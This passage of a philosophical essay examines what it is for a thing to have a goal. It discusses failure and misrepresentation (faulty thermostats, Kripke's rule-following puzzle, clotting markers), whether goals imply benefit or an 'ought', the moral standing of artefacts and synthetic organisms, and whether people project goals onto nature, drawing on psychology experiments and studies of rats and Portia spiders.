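This reply works for only one kind of failure. Neither the builder nor the goat in the avalanche made a mistake. If the strong reading requires only that a thing might not reach its end, the bookkeeper satisfies it, because the roof could fall in before she finishes the sum. But the stone that lands on a ledge satisfies it too, so the condition doesn't help separate goals from tendencies. If the strong reading requires that a thing be able to make mistakes, it still excludes the bookkeeper.

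The weak reading is more plausible, but it needs an addition. On that reading alone, light might seem to have a standard, because we can conceive of it taking a path that is not stationary. But such a path would count against the principle and not against the light. If the bookkeeper somehow wrote 115, the error would be in her ledger, and nobody would revise arithmetic. A thing with a goal doesn't have to be at any risk of failing to meet its standard, but if it did fail, the fault would have to lie in the thing and not in the standard.

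### Whether being able to fail is enough

A marble stuck halfway down a rough bowl has failed to reach the bottom only if the bottom was already its goal, so stopping there does not show that it has a goal. Similarly, salt added to water that already holds as much as it can will not dissolve, and Oderberg and colleagues point out that nobody would say this salt is failing to do what it should.

The same event can be a failure by one standard and irrelevant to another. In Fix's example, a burp spoils a song but not a walk, because singing requires certain sounds and walking doesn't. So we have to know what the person is doing before we can say whether anything has gone wrong.

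We therefore can't use the failure condition to work out which things have goals. At most, we can use it to learn something about a thing we already have reason to think has one. That reason has to come from whatever sets the standard, and the obvious place to look for it is the thing's behaviour.

### A thermostat that holds the wrong temperature

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its sensor reads ten degrees too low. When the room is at 25 degrees, the sensor reads 15, so the heater stays on until the room reaches 30. If persistence and plasticity determined a thing's goal, this thermostat, like the jammed one, would have 30 degrees as its goal, and it would be pursuing that goal very successfully.

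Most people would say it is failing to hold the room at 20. All three kinds of failure seem present: the room isn't at the right temperature, the sensor is faulty, and the heater runs when it should be off.

In identical rooms, the faulty thermostat with its dial at 20 and an accurate one with its dial at 30 would produce identical temperature records in any weather, including weather that never occurs. So the usual way to handle goals that a thing never reaches, which is to look at what it *would* do, doesn't help. The two thermostats differ when somebody turns both dials to 25, because the faulty one then holds its room at 35. But this shows only that the faulty thermostat keeps the room ten degrees above the number on its dial, not that the room should match the number.

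Examining the thermostat's mechanism does little to settle whether it has failed. The thermostat compares the sensor's reading with the setting and runs the heater until they match. If its goal is to make them match, it has succeeded, since the reading is 20 when the heater cuts out. It has failed only if the reading is meant to track the air temperature. There are good reasons to say that it is, such as the makers' intentions and the householder's wishes, but these are not facts about how the device behaves.

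Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in 1982. Suppose someone who has never added a number larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. *Going on as one ought* explains that this answer seems correct in two senses. It is the sum, and it fits what the person has always meant by "plus". Kripke's sceptic challenges the second claim, suggesting that, given the person's past use of the word, the answer should have been 5. It is surprisingly hard to say which fact about the person shows that the sceptic is wrong.

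The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with replying that the person was always disposed to answer 125: people's dispositions are finite, people make systematic errors, and meaning is normative. The faulty thermostat illustrates the second problem. A child who always forgets to carry will work out 68 + 57 as 115. If the child means by "plus" whatever operation fits the answers the child is disposed to give, then the child means an operation other than addition and performs it flawlessly. Similarly, if the thermostat's goal is whatever temperature it is disposed to hold, it can't be holding the wrong one.

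The third, more general problem is that a disposition concerns only what somebody will do or would do. If the child means addition, the child *should* answer 125, even if the child never will.

Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* notes that the argument has a poor reputation because neither Kripke nor his followers ever spelled it out in full. For goals, a modest version is enough. The two thermostats have the same disposition to hold a room at 30 degrees, but this is correct for one and incorrect for the other, so the disposition can't explain the difference. A history of selection or design can explain why a part counts as defective, and such a history is as natural as a disposition, so the difference need not lie outside nature.

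### Markers

The thermostat goes wrong because a part is faulty, but Hill and colleagues try to explain how living things can go wrong even when every part is working. They argue that goal-directed processes have normativity in common, since all of them can go correctly or incorrectly, and they use blood clotting to show how such processes go wrong.

An injury to an artery exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall. Platelets, the cell fragments that help start a clot, respond to a group of three amino acids that repeats along the collagen; they have no receptor for injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the repeating sequence a *marker* for injury, meaning a physical thing that indicates something the body may need to act on.

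Responding to a marker lets platelets act quickly, which matters when an animal is bleeding. Each injury exposes a different stretch of a collagen molecule that is thousands of amino acids long, and a short sequence that is always the same is much quicker to detect. But the same sequence can also appear on a fatty plaque in an artery where there is no injury. The platelets respond as usual, so a misplaced clot can form even though no receptor has malfunctioned.

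Stopping an action may depend on markers too. An animal eats to supply its tissues, but food often takes several hours to reach them. If the animal ate until its tissues had enough, it would eat far too much. It relies instead on markers such as the stretching of its stomach, which let it stop before it has reached its goal.

This account helps with an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells. They argued that, on Nagel's account, destroying those cells must then be its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the immune system responds to certain molecules as markers for infection. It attacks the body's own cells by mistake when they carry molecules it can't distinguish from those markers, and its goal is still to destroy infectious agents.

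One could ask why those molecules are only markers and not the target itself, or why the thermostat's reading should track the air. The best answer for the molecules is that attacking cells that carry them helps the animal only because infectious agents usually carry them. Likewise, clotting in response to the amino acids helps only because they usually signal an injury. This gives a principled way to distinguish what a process responds to from what it is for, but the distinction depends on what is useful to the animal.

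The account also explains why a physical description isn't enough to tell a correct response from a mistaken one. Hill and colleagues imagine variants of the amino acid sequence. One that differs greatly from the original might still trigger clotting when it should, while another that differs only slightly might trigger it too late, which could be fatal. If dangerous clots became more common, the second variant might be the better one, and its response would then be correct even though the chemistry was the same as before.

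Still, markers don't explain why anything has a goal. Hill and colleagues define a marker partly as something an organism could use to achieve a goal, so there must be a goal before there can be a marker. Oderberg and colleagues' definition of a mistake likewise assumes that there is a correct way to function, which they connect with survival, health and reproduction. The theory describes how things with goals go wrong, but other accounts have to supply the standard for what counts as going wrong.

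Non-living things can also respond to a marker when what it usually indicates is absent. A flare attracts a heat-seeking missile much as a plastic lure attracts a fish. Oderberg and colleagues accept that artefacts can make mistakes, but only by reference to the living thing that made or uses them, and they say that electrons make no mistakes.

They seem right to require more than the gap. A compass needle usually points north, but it swings away if there is iron beside it. A hiker relying on the compass may then walk in the wrong direction. But nothing has gone wrong if the same needle is lying loose in a drawer and turns towards a pair of scissors.

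## Does having a goal imply that something is good or ought to happen?

Failing at a goal doesn't seem to require that success would have been good. A burglar who spends all night on a safe and can't open it has failed, even though most people would be glad. The compass needle, by contrast, goes wrong in the hiker's hand but not in the drawer, apparently because somebody's good depends on it only when the hiker is using it.

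Philosophers often call goals "normative", and they may mean any of three claims:

- *The success claim:* a goal determines which outcomes count as reaching it and which count as missing it.
- *The benefit claim:* reaching the goal is good for something.
- *The ought claim:* the thing that has the goal ought to reach it.

Saying that an outcome would fulfill a goal is a weaker claim than saying it would be good for whoever has the goal, and saying that it ought to happen is stronger still. If a burglar is trying to open a safe, opening it would be a success and the money would do the burglar good, but it doesn't follow that the burglar ought to open it.

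In many disputes about whether goals are normative, people conflate these claims. When Hill and colleagues call goal-directed processes normative, they mean that such processes can go correctly or incorrectly, which is the success claim. Korsgaard said that there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong, but she was writing about principles with authority over what people do, which concerns the ought claim. One could agree with Hill and colleagues and still doubt that goals have any authority. Tugby separates the two questions. He requires a theory of functions to distinguish a thing that malfunctions from a thing that never had the function, and calls this a normative requirement. He leaves open whether function statements also entail value judgements, which he calls a difficult question.

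Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, moves directly from success to "ought". A student raises a hand to get the teacher's attention, even if the teacher never looks up. The aviation pioneer Samuel Langley built an apparatus to launch his flying machine, though the laws of physics made it impossible for the apparatus to work. Bauer concludes that a thing's function is what it *ought* to do, rather than what it does or could do. The examples do support the claim about success, since the apparatus failed at something definite. But if "ought" expresses an obligation, Langley's apparatus is a strange example, because people don't normally think anyone is obliged to do the impossible. The "ought" here seems to mean only that there was a standard and the apparatus fell short of it.

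### A marble that becomes an organ

Bedau defends a version of the benefit claim. He thinks the marble in the bowl lacks value, and that more mechanical complexity would never supply it. A steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine, but the marble's return to the bottom need not benefit anything.

He tests this by adding a benefit without changing the mechanism. In one example, a creature's organ of balance is something like a marble in a bowl, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In another, people put a bowl containing a marble on a surface and watch the marble to judge how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it did before, but now it is there for a purpose and belongs to a larger system that has goals.

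Bedau argues that being part of a large, complicated system is not enough to give a thing a purpose. A marble could be part of a solar system with many planets, moons, rings and comets, and it still would not have a purpose. Bedau uses this example to answer the objection that the larger system, rather than the benefit, makes the difference.

The reply shows that size and complexity aren't enough. But unlike the solar system, the creature both can benefit from things and already has goals. Bedau himself says that the marble contributes to the creature's goal of keeping its balance. Perhaps the marble gets its purpose from serving a goal, whether or not reaching that goal benefits anyone. Suppose a gambler uses the bowl to find the steadiest table for a card game that will ruin him. The bowl is for measuring stability, just as it would be if a builder used it. The example is also better evidence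 about functions than about goals, since nobody would say that the marble in the creature's ear is now trying to reach the bottom.

The view depends on what "good for" means. Bedau says that X is good for Y when, roughly, three conditions hold:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
2. Y's good doesn't depend on the value that anyone else places on Y.
3. X promotes those interests or is part of what they consist in.

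Water is good for a plant in this sense. It is in the plant's interest even though the plant takes no interest in water, since plants presumably have no attitudes at all. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, and it disappears when the water runs out. But keeping the vortex going doesn't make the water good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

Bedau admits that only a theory of value could explain why plants have interests and vortices don't, and he relies on the fact that most people agree that they differ in this way. Accounts based on self-maintenance offer one way to fill this important gap, since a plant rebuilds and regulates itself and a vortex doesn't. Bedau also says he doesn't mean ethical goodness. Water is good for a plant in the sense that it makes the plant better off, which botanists can test by experiment.

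Nguyen similarly argues that a part of a living thing has the function of doing something only if doing it is in itself good for the organism. This explains why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a noise, since the noise does the animal no good. Nguyen considers a man who is being tortured and can't escape. Staying alive may no longer be good for him, yet his heart's function is still to pump blood. Nguyen answers that performing a function has to be good only in some respect, not on balance. Being alive is still a good for the man, even though his suffering outweighs it.

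### Goals that benefit nobody

Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo at an enemy ship in the last minutes of a war, and the two sides make peace before it arrives. Nobody now wants the ship to sink, but the torpedo keeps steering by the sound of the ship's propellers, and it will miss if its rudder jams. The ship is still the torpedo's target, even though hitting it would be good for nobody.

Bedau allows for such cases in a note, where he says that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because an appropriate person may merely have believed or intended it to be. The torpedo's makers did intend this, so it meets his condition. But the amendment changes the view considerably, because the torpedo's goal now depends on what somebody once wanted, not on whether reaching it does any good. The amended view is hard to distinguish from the claim that the torpedo has a derived purpose.

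People's goals are a harder case for the amendment. Someone who burns their savings after a quarrel so that a relative won't inherit them has a clear goal, even though they know it will leave them poorer and do nobody else any good. Bedau could say that they must see some value in the relative's disappointment. But valuing an outcome would then be little more than wanting it, whereas the water was good for the plant because the plant was better off with it. The theory would then be using one word for two conditions, one for things with minds and one for things without.

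A behaviour also need not benefit the animal that performs it. Crickets infected with a hairworm often jump into water, where the worm comes out to breed and the cricket may drown. The jump benefits the worm, so it satisfies the requirement that the behaviour be good for something. But we can't infer from this whether the goal is the worm's or the cricket's, or whether the cricket has any goal in jumping.

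Benefit is still a good guide to the goals of plants and simple animals, because they have no desires and so can't want things that are bad for them. But goals in general don't have to benefit anyone, since people pursue many things that do nobody any good.

### Success without an "ought"

On a deflationary view, having a goal implies only that a thing can succeed or fail at it. Whether a clot formed at the wound or somewhere else is a plain fact, and so is whether the torpedo hit the ship. On this view, neither fact implies anything about what the clot or the torpedo ought to have done.

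In *Norms of Nature*, Davies argues against philosophers who derive natural norms from a history of success, usually in natural selection. According to Brandon's review of the book, Davies asks what it could mean to say that a heart is "supposed to" pump if the only facts are that earlier hearts pumped and that selection favoured them for it. On Davies's account, people are tempted to say this because they mistake their own expectation for a natural norm. We expect the next heart to pump because most of the hearts we have examined did, and because we have begun to understand the system they belong to.

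William James made a similar point in 1890, in a passage that Bauer quotes. He wrote that when we talk about evolution, we treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", although physically it is only one result among others. Bauer also objects that norms affect what people do, as when somebody who knows the rules of grammar corrects a sentence that breaks them, but a norm that lineages should survive would not affect which of them died out. He still thinks there are norms in nature, and looks for them where something corrects departures from them in a targeted way. If the correction is random or lies wholly in the past, he counts the norm as ersatz.

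The philosopher Robert Cummins reached a deflationary view of functions by another route. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he observed that nearly all philosophers since the late 1950s had assumed that scientists ascribe a function to an organ to explain why the organ is there. In *Neo-teleology*, he argues against the idea that functions explain this at all. On the approach that Brandon traces to Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to a wider system, as the heart's pumping contributes to distributing nutrients. Saying that a part makes such a contribution doesn't imply that it ought to.

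This approach tends to yield too many functions. The sound of the heart helps doctors make diagnoses, but we don't usually call that a function of the heart. Davies tries to reduce the number by requiring a hierarchy in which parts contribute to some higher-level capacity of the whole. The menstrual cycle has such a hierarchy but the water cycle doesn't, so clouds don't have the function of watering plants. He accepts that a great many functions will remain.

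Davies also argues, in *Malfunctions* (2000) and in the book, that selected-effects theories can't provide the standard they are meant to provide. Natural selection needs variation, and the ancestors of today's animals had many kinds of heart. Some pumped well and spread, while others did not. If the function belongs only to the kind that pumped well, the standard doesn't apply to a heart that can't pump, because that heart is not of that kind. If the heart belongs only to the broader category that includes every variant, the standard still doesn't apply, because selection didn't favour that whole category.

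Millikan can reply that a diseased heart still belongs to the lineage of hearts that pumped, which seems enough to explain how it can be defective. But Davies could accept every fact about the lineage and still ask why the heart *ought* to resemble its ancestors. Descent gives us a standard for judging the heart, but the history of selection doesn't show that the heart ought to meet it.

Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, makes the same point about artefacts. A good knife is one that cuts well, and anyone who doesn't know this hardly knows what a knife is. But learning that a cotton knife would be a bad knife doesn't by itself give a knife-maker a reason to use steel. That reason comes from somebody's need to cut something. Calling arsenic a very good poison doesn't amount to recommending it, and Silverstein isn't criticising his wife when he judges that she would make a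 terrible assassin. He calls such judgements "teleology masquerading as normativity".

Judith Jarvis Thomson disagrees. She thinks that real directives follow from what things are for, such as that a toaster ought to toast bread. Silverstein finds this strained. He doesn't mind if people call such directives normative in a broad sense, but he thinks they can't support criticism of anyone. Saying that a toaster ought to toast bread, in Thomson's sense, adds nothing to saying that it is for toasting bread.

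The philosopher David Velleman holds that all action aims at understanding what one is doing, and that our reasons get their force from this aim. Silverstein raises the same question about this view, asking how a fact about what drives our behaviour could settle what we have reason to do. An example shows why this is hard to answer. If a burglar is going to open a safe, the burglar in a sense ought to bring a drill, but could satisfy that "ought" just as well by going home.

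The deflationary view is therefore right about the ought claim, at least where "ought" means more than meeting a standard. It is less convincing if it takes the standard for granted. Anyone can invent a standard for the marble, such as reaching the rim of the bowl, and the marble will in fact fail to meet it. The view also has to explain what makes a standard the thing's own. Bedau can say that benefit does, which is why he denies that his crystals are for breaking. Davies and Cummins can appeal to a part's role in a larger system, but they then have to say which of the system's capacities matters. For an animal, it is natural to choose the capacities that keep it alive and healthy, and that choice looks very much like a judgement about what is good for the animal.

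### An "ought" without a designer

Hannah Ginsborg's *Oughts without Intentions* (2014) draws on Kant to keep the "ought" in biological functions without supposing that anyone intended anything. On this view, to regard a thing as a purpose is to regard it as being as it ought to be.

For example, a gardener who finds a beech leaf with a piece missing sees a leaf that isn't as it should be, whereas nothing is wrong with a stone that has the same notch. The gardener can think this about the leaf without believing that anybody designed it. The thought also doesn't seem to be about benefit, since one damaged leaf doesn't harm the tree.

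Davies would say that his account of expectations explains this, because most beech leaves are whole. But surprise is different from finding fault. Somebody who has picked up a hundred smooth pebbles on a beach may be surprised by a jagged one, but won't think anything is wrong with it. Understanding the wider system doesn't turn surprise into finding fault either. Nineteenth-century astronomers understood the solar system very well, and when Uranus did not follow the orbit they expected, they looked for another planet pulling on it, rather than concluding that Uranus was defective, and found Neptune.

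So a Kantian can fairly claim that biologists who call a leaf damaged or a clot misplaced mean more than that they expected something different. A defender of the value view will ask why we think this way about leaves and not about planets. The likely answer is that leaves benefit the tree. Losing a piece of one leaf makes no difference, but a tree without leaves would starve. If so, the Kantian "ought" depends on benefit, even though the gardener isn't thinking about benefit when looking at a particular leaf.

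The Kantian formula is also about how people *regard* things. Davies can accept that biologists can't help seeing leaves this way and still deny that any leaf ought to be whole. The formula describes the thought he wants to explain away, but a Kantian needs a further argument to defend that thought.

### The circle of goals and goods

The value view explains a thing's goals by what is good for it. A tradition in ethics that goes back to Aristotle does the reverse and explains what is good by appeal to goals. *The good and the powers* (Paolini Paoletti 2023) develops a modern version, in which a good member of a kind is one that fulfils, or is disposed to fulfil, the goals essential to that kind. If living according to reason is an essential goal of human beings, reaching that goal makes Socrates a good human being. Building a big house doesn't, even if it is one of his goals, because that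 goal isn't essential to human beings.

Together, the two views seem circular. If both are right, growing is a goal of the plant because it is good for the plant, and it is good for the plant because it is one of the plant's goals.

Bedau gives three replies to the charge of circularity. First, the circle arises only for those who combine the value view with a goal-based theory of the good, and there are other theories of the good. Second, even that combination might not be circular, depending on the details. Third, if it is circular, the two theories could still be informative. We can explain many concepts only together with related ones, and people can understand what a goal is without realising that it involves value, and can understand value without thinking of goals.

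The first reply is correct, but it is harder to use than it looks. The main rivals to a goal-based theory say that a thing's good consists in pleasure or in getting what it wants. A plant feels and wants nothing, so a defender has to appeal to something like its health or survival. The circle can then easily return, as an example from Nguyen shows. Some animals breed once and die because their adrenal glands release lethal amounts of hormones during mating. Nguyen says that this serves the animal's interests in one respect, by helping it reproduce. But it is not obvious why reproducing is good for an animal that dies from it. If the answer is that the animal's body and behaviour are directed towards reproduction, then the goal is again being used to explain the good.

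Bedau's last reply is a fair answer to the charge that the account is uninformative. But a circular pair of theories can't settle a disputed case. One philosopher may say that a thermostat has the goal of holding a room at 20 degrees and that 20 degrees is good for it, while another may deny both. Each position is consistent, and a theory that only links goals to goods gives us no reason to prefer either.

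Paolini Paoletti lists difficulties that explaining goods in terms of goals has of its own. A missile that works perfectly reaches its goal by causing death and destruction. Something isn't good just because it helps a demon achieve its ends. These cases suggest that reaching a goal can make something good only if the goal is already good. A defender can distinguish being a good missile from being a good thing, but that distinction raises Silverstein's point about arsenic again.

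### Moral standing

If something has a good of its own, people can harm it, and it makes sense to ask whether they should avoid harming it, a question nobody asks about a bathtub vortex. Some environmental philosophers hold that every living thing matters morally because it has a good of its own. Other philosophers, such as Peter Singer, think that only beings that can feel have interests.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler took up the question for synthetic organisms, which people design and build but which are also alive. They began with natural organisms that can't feel. Acid rain is bad for a sugar maple, whether or not anybody cares about the tree. As Nguyen reports, Basl and Sandler think that such claims are arbitrary unless something explains what the tree's good rests on. They find the explanation in selection:

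1. The parts and processes of a maple are there because selection favoured what they did.
2. Anything with parts selected in this way is organised towards goals.
3. Anything organised towards goals has a good of its own, and its goals determine what that good is.

It follows that a maple has a good of its own. A synthetic bacterium does too, because its designers selected its parts for what they do. Unfortunately, by the same argument, a wheelbarrow also has a good of its own, because its makers had a reason for giving it two handles about three feet apart.

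Basl and Sandler looked for a relevant difference between organisms and artefacts and didn't find one. Saying that only living things count repeats the claim at issue. Many artefacts, like organisms, respond to their own condition, as a computer does when it speeds up its fan to prevent overheating. Being made for human use doesn't set artefacts apart either, because people also bred blueberry bushes for use, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes.

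The most natural suggestion is that a wheelbarrow's goals are really its maker's, but Basl and Sandler reply that this confuses where a goal came from with whose goal it is. If parents arrange their child's genes and upbringing so that the child will want to be a musician, their intentions explain the child's goal, but the goal still belongs to the child. Basl and Sandler therefore accept that artefacts have a good of their own. They suggest that even if human beings died out, soaking in water would still be bad for cast-iron pans.

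The comparison with the child is weak. We can tell that the goal is the child's because the child wants to play, practises, and would be disappointed to fail. None of this depends on what the parents had in mind. The only reason to say the wheelbarrow has a goal is that somebody made it for a purpose.

The pan example also seems plausible partly because people want pans to last. Shipbuilders bolt blocks of zinc to steel hulls so that the zinc will corrode instead of the steel. The block's purpose is to corrode, so Basl and Sandler's third premise implies that corroding away would be good for the block. It seems more sensible to say that the corrosion is good for the ship's owner and that nothing is good or bad for the block.

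The same difficulty affects synthetic organisms. Suppose a laboratory builds two identical cells, one to live as long as possible and the other to detect a certain poison by bursting on contact with it. On Basl and Sandler's account, the poison would be bad for the first cell and good for the second. They accept that identical organisms can differ in this way, and that an exact double of a flower, formed by chance, would have no good of its own, so watering it would not benefit it. Most people would find it easier to believe that the poison harms both cells and that water helps the flower.

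Nguyen's approach avoids these results by explaining a part's function by the good it serves, rather than the reverse. On his view, a nutrient-rich environment is good for a synthetic cell because the cell is alive, whatever its makers intended, and the cell's parts have functions because they serve that good. This approach gives a better answer about the cells, but it leaves what a living thing's good rests on to further argument, so it doesn't meet Basl and Sandler's demand for an explanation. The accounts based on self-maintenance come closest to providing one, since both cells would have to keep themselves going and the zinc block would not.

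Basl and Sandler hold that having a good of one's own is necessary for moral standing but not sufficient, so they don't conclude that wheelbarrows have moral standing. The good of a pan may have a weaker claim on people than the good of a maple, or no claim, and Basl and Sandler leave open how people should respond to either. Having a good of its own doesn't establish moral standing for a maple or a synthetic cell either. A biologist may be able to show that acid rain harms the maple, but showing that anyone has a reason to prevent that harm takes a moral argument.

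## Do people find goals or project them?

A firefly flashes to attract a mate, a tadpole grows into a frog, and an immune system produces T cells to fight infection. Theorists have counted all three processes as goal-directed, but Okasha suggests that they may have nothing in common except how we react to them. Each looks to us much as it would if something were consciously aiming at a result, or if somebody had designed it to produce one. On this *projectivist* hypothesis, people project goals onto nature instead of discovering them there.

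Woodfield's view requires a real likeness between wanting and whatever drives the tadpole's growth. The projectivist hypothesis is more sceptical because it requires only a fact about the people watching the tadpole.

Okasha gives three reasons for taking the hypothesis seriously. One is that the term "goal-directed" is common in neuroscience and psychology but rare in general biology, where biologists use "function" all the time. He doesn't put much weight on this, because biologists can ascribe a goal without using the word, for example by writing that a bird is looking for a mate.

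Another reason is that the class is mixed. It includes the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine. Each reliably reaches an end point, but a biologist who learns how a salamander regrows a leg learns nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream. The third reason is that people seem to have a built-in tendency to see purposes where there are none, and scientists and philosophers may have it too.

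He would give up the hypothesis if goal-directed processes turned out to share an internal mechanism, which he thinks would most likely be an inner representation of the goal. Similar behaviour would not be enough. Requiring a shared mechanism seems too strict. Carbon monoxide and snake venom kill in quite different ways, and understanding one is little help in understanding the other, but people don't project poisonousness onto them, because both really do harm the body. Goals could likewise be real without having a common mechanism, although a defender of this view would have to say what goal-directed processes do have in common.

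### Seeing goals in moving shapes

The classic evidence that people see too many goals comes from Heider and Simmel (1944), *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

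Viewers who saw goals in the cardboard shapes may have been following a story that Heider and Simmel had put into the film, as readers of a comic strip do. Heider and Simmel moved the shapes by hand between exposures, and they themselves describe the scenes with words such as "fight" and "chases". So the viewers' descriptions may not be pure projection, even though pieces of cardboard have no goals.

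They also showed the film backwards to 44 other students, which should have removed any planned story. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill; in another, two parents were quarrelling over a child. But these students also had to answer questions about what kind of person each shape was, which invited such stories. The students who weren't asked these questions had seen the film forwards, with its planned story. Seventy-five years later, *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* returned to the question with 66 viewers and 32 new animations, but these animations were also designed to depict social plots.

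The tendency starts early. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the sensible route to its goal. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was never in its way did not look longer at the jump.

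That comparison shows that infants don't see a goal in just any movement. They respond to whether the movement suits the obstacle, a form of plasticity that really is there on the screen. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, similarly writes that young infants interpret *certain* actions in terms of goals.

It is also unclear whether infants think of the circle as having a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which reports related findings with nine-month-olds, distinguishes two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation. If so, seeing a goal need not start from a comparison with conscious aiming, contrary to what Okasha's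 hypothesis suggests.

### Scientists in a hurry

Adults who know better can also slip into explaining things by purposes. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013), physical scientists judged explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", some of them under time pressure. Those who had to hurry accepted more of the unwarranted explanations. In a follow-up described in the magazine The Psychologist, humanities academics also accepted more of them when hurried. They accepted fewer than college students did, but no more than the physical scientists. A long education seems to reduce the tendency, and training in physical science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

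Kelemen and colleagues take this to mean that explaining things by their purpose is a default, which people override when they have time to think. If this default is part of human nature, it should also appear in places with very different religious and philosophical traditions. Rottman (2017) chose China as a test for this reason, and says a growing body of research supports the view that the bias develops reliably and is hard to shift.

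The study of scientists bears only indirectly on goals. Somebody who agrees that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe is saying what the oxygen is for, but not that the tree is trying to help animals. They may attribute the purpose to a designer or to nature as a whole. The scientists also did better with more time. If people can correct a bias by thinking, they have reason to take that time, but the bias doesn't justify distrusting every conclusion they reach.

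### What follows from a bias

People's tendency to see goals explains why somebody might report a goal where there is none, but we can't infer from it how often reports of goals are wrong. The same is true of the tendency to see faces. People see faces in clouds and in the fronts of cars, but it doesn't follow that they are mistaken when they see a friend's face.

Even so, the bias weakens the common appeal to cases that seem obvious. Bedau, Nagel and Mayr all tested accounts of goals against cases like the woodpecker. If people would see a goal in the woodpecker whether or not it had one, their seeing one is not much evidence that it does. Philosophers who appeal to clear cases therefore need some further reason to trust their judgments about them.

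But psychologists can't use the bias to show that *all* goal ascriptions are mistaken. To find that scientists accept too many purpose-based explanations, Kelemen and colleagues first had to decide which ones were unwarranted. An experiment that counted every such explanation as wrong would measure how often people accept them, but couldn't show that people accept them in the wrong cases. The projectivist can reply that the standard comes from human action, because people really do have purposes, and that the error is to ascribe purposes to trees and tadpoles as well. This reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it accepts that some goals are real.

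The ethologist David McFarland went further and, according to Okasha, held that not even people have goals and that natural selection has programmed us to believe falsely that we do. He apparently held this view because he did not believe in mental representations, seeing no way to reconcile beliefs and desires with what neuroscience finds in the brain. The evidence from the films and the hurried scientists does not support such a broad claim, which needs its own argument. If people do act on mental representations, Okasha sees every reason to allow that some other animals do too, because their nervous systems are similar to ours and we share ancestors with them.

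### Rats and spoiled food

A better way to check a goal ascription is to look for a difference that the observer's reaction could not produce. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), did this in two experiments with hungry rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then used illness to put some rats off the earned food and others off the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those put off the earned food pressed less than those put off the free food.

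The design rules out two simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain why one group pressed less. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing that it now led to something nasty. They had learned separately that pressing brought this food and that this food was bad, and they had to combine the two.

Other rats go on pressing for food they no longer want. This habit is more likely to form if food became available only at irregular intervals during training, so that pressing faster gained them little. Rats tend to remain sensitive to the value of the food if pressing faster brought them more of it.

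Before the food is spoiled, an onlooker would probably say that both kinds of rat are pressing to get food. If the onlooker is projecting this goal, they are projecting it onto both kinds, so projection can't explain why one kind stops pressing once the food is spoiled and the other carries on.

Brain damage can remove the ability that the test detects. In another experiment, researchers trained hungry rats on two levers, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution, and then let them fill up on one of these foods. Healthy rats then pressed less on the lever that had delivered that food. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, pressed less on both levers after filling up on either food.

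Dickinson's second test requires the animal to be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. For instance, if the experimenter changes which action produces the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this test is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else. He would accept behaviour so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits this criterion is vaguer, and doubts that any explicit test of behaviour will settle every case.

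### The detours of *Portia*

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes on which they lose sight of their prey. Before setting out, the spider turns slowly back and forth as if comparing routes. Okasha uses it as an example of mistaken goal ascription. He says experiments have shown that the spider does not plan and only follows a rule about horizontal lines.

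The main evidence for the rule comes from Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*. They let spiders look at two raised routes towards a lure, and in some trials one route had a gap. The spiders inspected both routes and chose the complete one. *The Implausible Nature of Portia*, a chapter of Louise Barrett's *Beyond the Brain* (2011), explains how they could do this without a plan:

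1. The spider scans away from the prey for as long as it sees an unbroken horizontal line.
2. When it reaches the end of a line or a gap, it turns back towards the prey.
3. As a result, it spends more and more of its time looking at the complete route.
4. It then walks towards whatever it has looked at most.

If the spider gets there and still can't reach the prey, it looks around again and picks another object to walk to. It can get round a complicated obstacle this way without ever working out the whole route.

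Later experiments make it harder to believe that this is all the spider does. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) put spiders on a tower from which they could see two walkways, only one of which led to prey. The spiders could not see the prey after climbing down, and sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species tested chose correctly more often than not. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this work in which the experimenters removed the prey lures after the spider left the tower, and 251 spiders chose the right walkway while 15 chose the wrong one.

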